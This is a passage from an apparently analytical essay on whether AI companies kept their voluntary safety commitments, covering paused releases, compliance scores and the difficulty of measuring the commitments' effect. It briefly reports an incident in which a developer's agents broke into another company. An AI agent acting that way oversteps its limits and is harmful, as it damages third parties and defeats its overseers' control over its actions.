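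OpenAI's preparation was also incomplete. It had defined the Critical level in 2023, but in August 2026 it had to pause work on Astra because parts of its research environment weren't secure enough for a model at that level.

### Promises that hold only while they are cheap

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* takes the opposite view, arguing that being a "responsible AI company" was always a position in the market, and that Anthropic had already dropped its last binding commitment before it raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's and filed to go public. Much of the table fits this reading. In the 2025 cases, developers applied their rules, which required them to add safeguards to products they then released on schedule. Companies revised or failed to keep the promises that could have stopped them for months or taken a fifth of their computing power.

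The White House scores also partly fit this pattern. Every company reported what its models could do, which is also good advertising. Far fewer showed that they protected model weights, which is expensive and wins few customers. But a low score on security could mean either that a company did little to protect its weights or that it kept its protections secret.

Some of the broken commitments would have taken almost no sacrifice to keep, which is a problem for this reading. Google would have lost little by publishing a report three weeks earlier, and xAI could have finished its framework on time. Carelessness, or having no one responsible for meeting the deadline, explains these failures better than the sacrifice involved.

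The more important objection is that the critic's essay predates the events of late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped profitable work and OpenAI gave up a planned release. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for its mission. thezvi thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes fails to do the right thing, and sometimes has little choice.

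The summer pauses look partly like that last kind. A developer whose agents have just broken into another company faces lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, so stopping to repair its systems may hurt it less than continuing. The pauses were also short, and the two companies slowed down at about the same time, which limited how far either fell behind the other. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post observed that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it that autumn by about as much as the delay Anthropic announced in November.

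Even an expensive pause supports the case for advance commitments only if a commitment caused it. The four unplanned decisions show that developers will sometimes stop when they are alarmed, but a company with no policy might have done the same after the same incidents. On this evidence, the view that developers stop only when they have little to lose is too cynical about the companies. It may still be right about their promises, since no developer is known to have accepted a long and expensive halt because an earlier rule required one.

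### Without a comparison group

Measuring what the commitments achieved would require knowing what the same companies would have done without them. Comparing companies that made promises with companies that didn't is a poor substitute, because careful companies are more likely to make promises.

Suppose ten cautious developers add strong safeguards before 80 per cent of risky launches and ten careless ones do so before 30 per cent, whether or not they have promised to. If eight of the cautious developers and two of the careless ones sign a commitment, the signatories will add safeguards 70 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. The commitment will appear to raise the rate by 30 percentage points, but the difference comes entirely from which developers signed.

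The White House study avoids this mistake but can't measure the effect either, because all 16 companies had signed. Their scores ranged from 13 to 83 per cent. Since they made essentially the same promises, most of that range must be due to something else, such as the companies' size, how relevant the promises were to their business, or how much they publish. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report which of their actions they changed because of a commitment. That would help, though companies have an obvious motive to credit their promises.

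Comparing risks within one company would remove some of these differences. For example, OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked both persuasion and cyberattacks, but the 2025 version dropped persuasion as a tracked category. If OpenAI were later much less prepared for models that manipulate people than for models that attack computers, its continued commitment on cyberattacks might be part of the reason. But OpenAI chose which risks to keep tracking, and it probably kept those it already took most seriously.

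The public record is also incomplete, and the gaps could make developers look either more or less faithful to their commitments than they were. Outsiders hear about a threshold mainly when a company announces that a model has crossed it or might have. They hear much less about meetings in which staff decided that a model fell just short, where rationalization would do the most damage, and they rarely hear about projects that a company quietly abandoned because they would have triggered a rule. Developers could fill some of these gaps by keeping a dated record of every close decision, including the test results and any objections, and letting an outside evaluator read it.
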